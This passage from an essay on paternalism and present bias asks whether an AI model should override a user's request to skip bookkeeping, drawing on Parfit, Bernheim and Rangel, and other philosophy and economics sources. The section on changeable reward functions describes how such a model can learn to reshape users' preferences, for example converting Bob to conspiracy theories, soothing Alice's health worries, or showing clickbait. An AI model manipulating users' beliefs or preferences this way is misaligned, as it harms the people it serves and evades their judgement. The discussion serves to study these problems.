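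Parfit also asks the reader to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either the patient had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, and few would call that irrational, so most people already let timing count for something. Grief is bad for people without being irrational, Parfit says, so favouring the near future may be bad for Proximus without being irrational either.

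The first of these points has a good reply. Parfit argues against the theory that each person should do whatever is best for themselves, and a helper needn't hold that theory. Someone who thinks that every pain counts equally, whoever feels it and whenever, can consistently say that Proximus is wrong. But a helper who acts on this view imposes a standard that Proximus has considered and rejected, which is what people usually object to in paternalism.

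Another reply appeals to compensation. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* sets out this argument and connects it with the philosopher David Brink. A person who accepts a smaller benefit now gets the larger one later, as Mira does when she gives up an hour and gets the week back, so nobody loses out for the sake of someone else.

This depends on the two Miras being the same person in the way that matters. Frederick and colleagues consider Parfit's work on personal identity the most compelling argument that discounting is rational. People's hopes, loves and ideals change over time, and Parfit argues that it can't be irrational to care less about a future self with whom one has less in common. That might justify some neglect of old age, but it does little to justify neglecting next month. Frederick tested whether people who expect to change more also discount money more steeply, and found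 no relation. Changing identity therefore doesn't seem to be why people discount, even if it could justify discounting.

The same idea can also support intervention. If next month's Mira is partly a different person, tonight's Mira is leaving a week of work to someone who has no say. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* points out that some choices harm people's future selves in ways that would be wrong if done to others. So defending Mira's request by separating her from her later self also weakens the claim that the request concerns only her.

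According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, most philosophers have thought it irrational to favour the near future at all, while contemporary economists object only when it makes people's choices inconsistent. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't.

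A more practical test is whether someone keeps the preference after hearing why it might be a mistake. Frederick and colleagues note that people who misjudge a probability will often admit the error once someone points it out, whereas people with unusual preferences about time generally don't think they have made one. In one study, most people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They still preferred it after the researchers explained that, with sensible saving, the falling salary would let them spend more in every period. They may have doubted that they would save, which would be a good reason. Mira may have a good reason too, and an assistant that overrides her won't learn what it is.

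### When the plan and the day disagree

Suppose Mira planned on Sunday to do the receipts on Monday, but on Monday she wants to skip them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge people's welfare that never overrules their choices. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. On Sunday Mira chose to do the receipts, and on Monday she chose to skip them, so neither option counts as better.

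Some people would favor the choice Mira made on Sunday, because distance protects her from temptation. Others would favor her choice on Monday, because people appreciate how tiresome a task is only when they face it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which one should count. Asking Mira beforehand wouldn't help, because her answer would be another choice made at a distance.

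Refusing to take sides has a cost. Suppose a person has the two-part impatience that Abbring and colleagues studied, with β applied to everything after today and δ to each day of delay. If every choice counts as evidence, Bernheim and Rangel prove that a plan *c′* is better than a plan *c″* only when

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\beta\delta)^{t}\,u(c'_t) \;>\; u(c''_0) + \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^{t}\,u(c''_t)$$

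where *u*(*c<sub>t</sub>*) is the value of what the person gets *t* days from now. The left side applies β again for every day of delay, because someone who decides day by day could apply it each time. Take β as 0.95 and δ as almost 1, and treat Mira's week as 40 free hours that arrive together in 30 days. Doing the receipts is then worth 40 × 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 8.6 hours, against one hour for skipping them, so it is clearly better. If the same 40 hours arrived in a year, they would count for about a thousandth of a second, and the standard couldn't recommend the extra hour of work. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it may suit short-term procrastination better than retirement planning.

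They do allow a helper to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. Pulling them back doesn't overrule their preference, because they want to cross safely. Mira's request would be the same kind of mistake if she didn't know about the tax return, and the assistant could treat it as one without judging how patient she ought to be.

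People sometimes say in advance which self should have authority. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man she married, and feel that her husband can no longer release her from it.

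That case is unusual and depends on a profound change over many years. Ordinarily, Parfit says, most people believe that the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise said. If a general orders an attack and tells the troops to ignore any later order, they should still obey a later order to retreat. The exception is when someone's judgement is clouded, as when a person who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. If Mira had told her assistant on Sunday to insist on the receipts, it would have good reason to remind her on Monday, but it would need evidence of more than tiredness to refuse her.

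Waiting to see what Mira thinks afterwards has some appeal because hindsight ratings can reflect facts that a chatbot concealed, but hindsight has its own bias. Parfit reports that he remembers three days of severe pain in 1979 with complete indifference, though the prospect of three such days would distress him. By the summer, Mira may be similarly indifferent to a lost week, but her indifference wouldn't show that the loss was small.

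### Preferences that the assistant can change

A later judgement is an even less reliable guide if the assistant helped to form it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the designers trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her to eat better. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

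Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function change over time. They write θ<sub>*t*</sub> for the person's state of mind at step *t*, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub> for how the person would judge an outcome in that state. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the designers have to decide which state of mind to use when evaluating outcomes.

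They compare eight ways to decide. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, and the first one costs him 100 points, but it turns him into someone who gains 100 points from each one after that. Here is what happens under five of the eight:

| Whose judgement counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him if it plans for more than two steps |
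| Bob's at the end | The system converts him even if it plans for only one step |
| Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | It depends which one they choose |
| Every state of mind he could reach, all of which must prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing | The system does nothing |

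Carroll and colleagues put work on correcting cognitive biases, including Evans's earlier work, in the fourth row. Correcting biases can work well, but someone has to decide which version of the person is correct. The rule in the last row resembles Bernheim and Rangel's standard and shares its weakness of giving no guidance when a person's possible selves disagree.

In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that trusts his initial judgement also pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

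Designers also cannot solve the problem by changing how far ahead the system itself plans. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob if his judgement at each moment counts. But it may show people clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. A system with a long horizon would avoid the clickbait, but its horizon is long enough for it to gain from changing what people want.

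The wording of even a simple question can influence the answer. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by George Loewenstein in which people who didn't expect a video recorder for another year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. An assistant could ask Mira whether she would spend an hour to save a week, or whether she would give up her evening to make next month easier. The facts are the same, but she may answer differently. The assistant should probably state plainly what she would lose either way and add nothing else, especially if its designers reward it for one of the answers.

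### What better inference could settle

Much of the disagreement about Mira is about facts. She may not have known that the tax return needs the notes, or she may have an accountant who will write them. Frederick and colleagues distinguish *time discounting*, which is giving a later outcome less weight for any reason, from *time preference*, which is giving it less weight because it comes later. If Mira thinks she will have sold the stall by then, she is discounting the week because of a belief, and the assistant can check whether that belief is true.

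The assistant could also learn how much weight Mira gives to later costs, as long as it doesn't assume that the same weight applies to every decision. In Thaler's experiment, people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. An assistant that learned Mira's patience from small errands would badly underestimate it when helping her with a mortgage.

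Suppose the assistant has learned that Mira understands the consequences of skipping the notes, is thinking clearly, and gives next month's hours a weight of one fiftieth. On Sunday she felt differently, next month she will be furious, and by the summer she won't care. The assistant can't learn from more data about Mira which of these attitudes it should serve. Even assuming full knowledge of people's reward functions and how those functions change, Carroll and colleagues found no rule that worked well in every case.

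When an adult is dealing with her own paperwork, the assistant should probably tell her about the week once and then do as she says. It may be wrong about the tax return or about her, and she is the one who will lose the time. It would have a stronger case for insisting if the loss were permanent or fell on someone else, or if she had asked it in advance to insist.

Often the assistant can also make the choice matter less. While the purchases are recent, it could save the suppliers' emails and draft a guess at what each purchase was for. That would take none of Mira's evening and might cut next month's work from a week to a day. She would presumably welcome this whether asked on Sunday, on Monday or next month.
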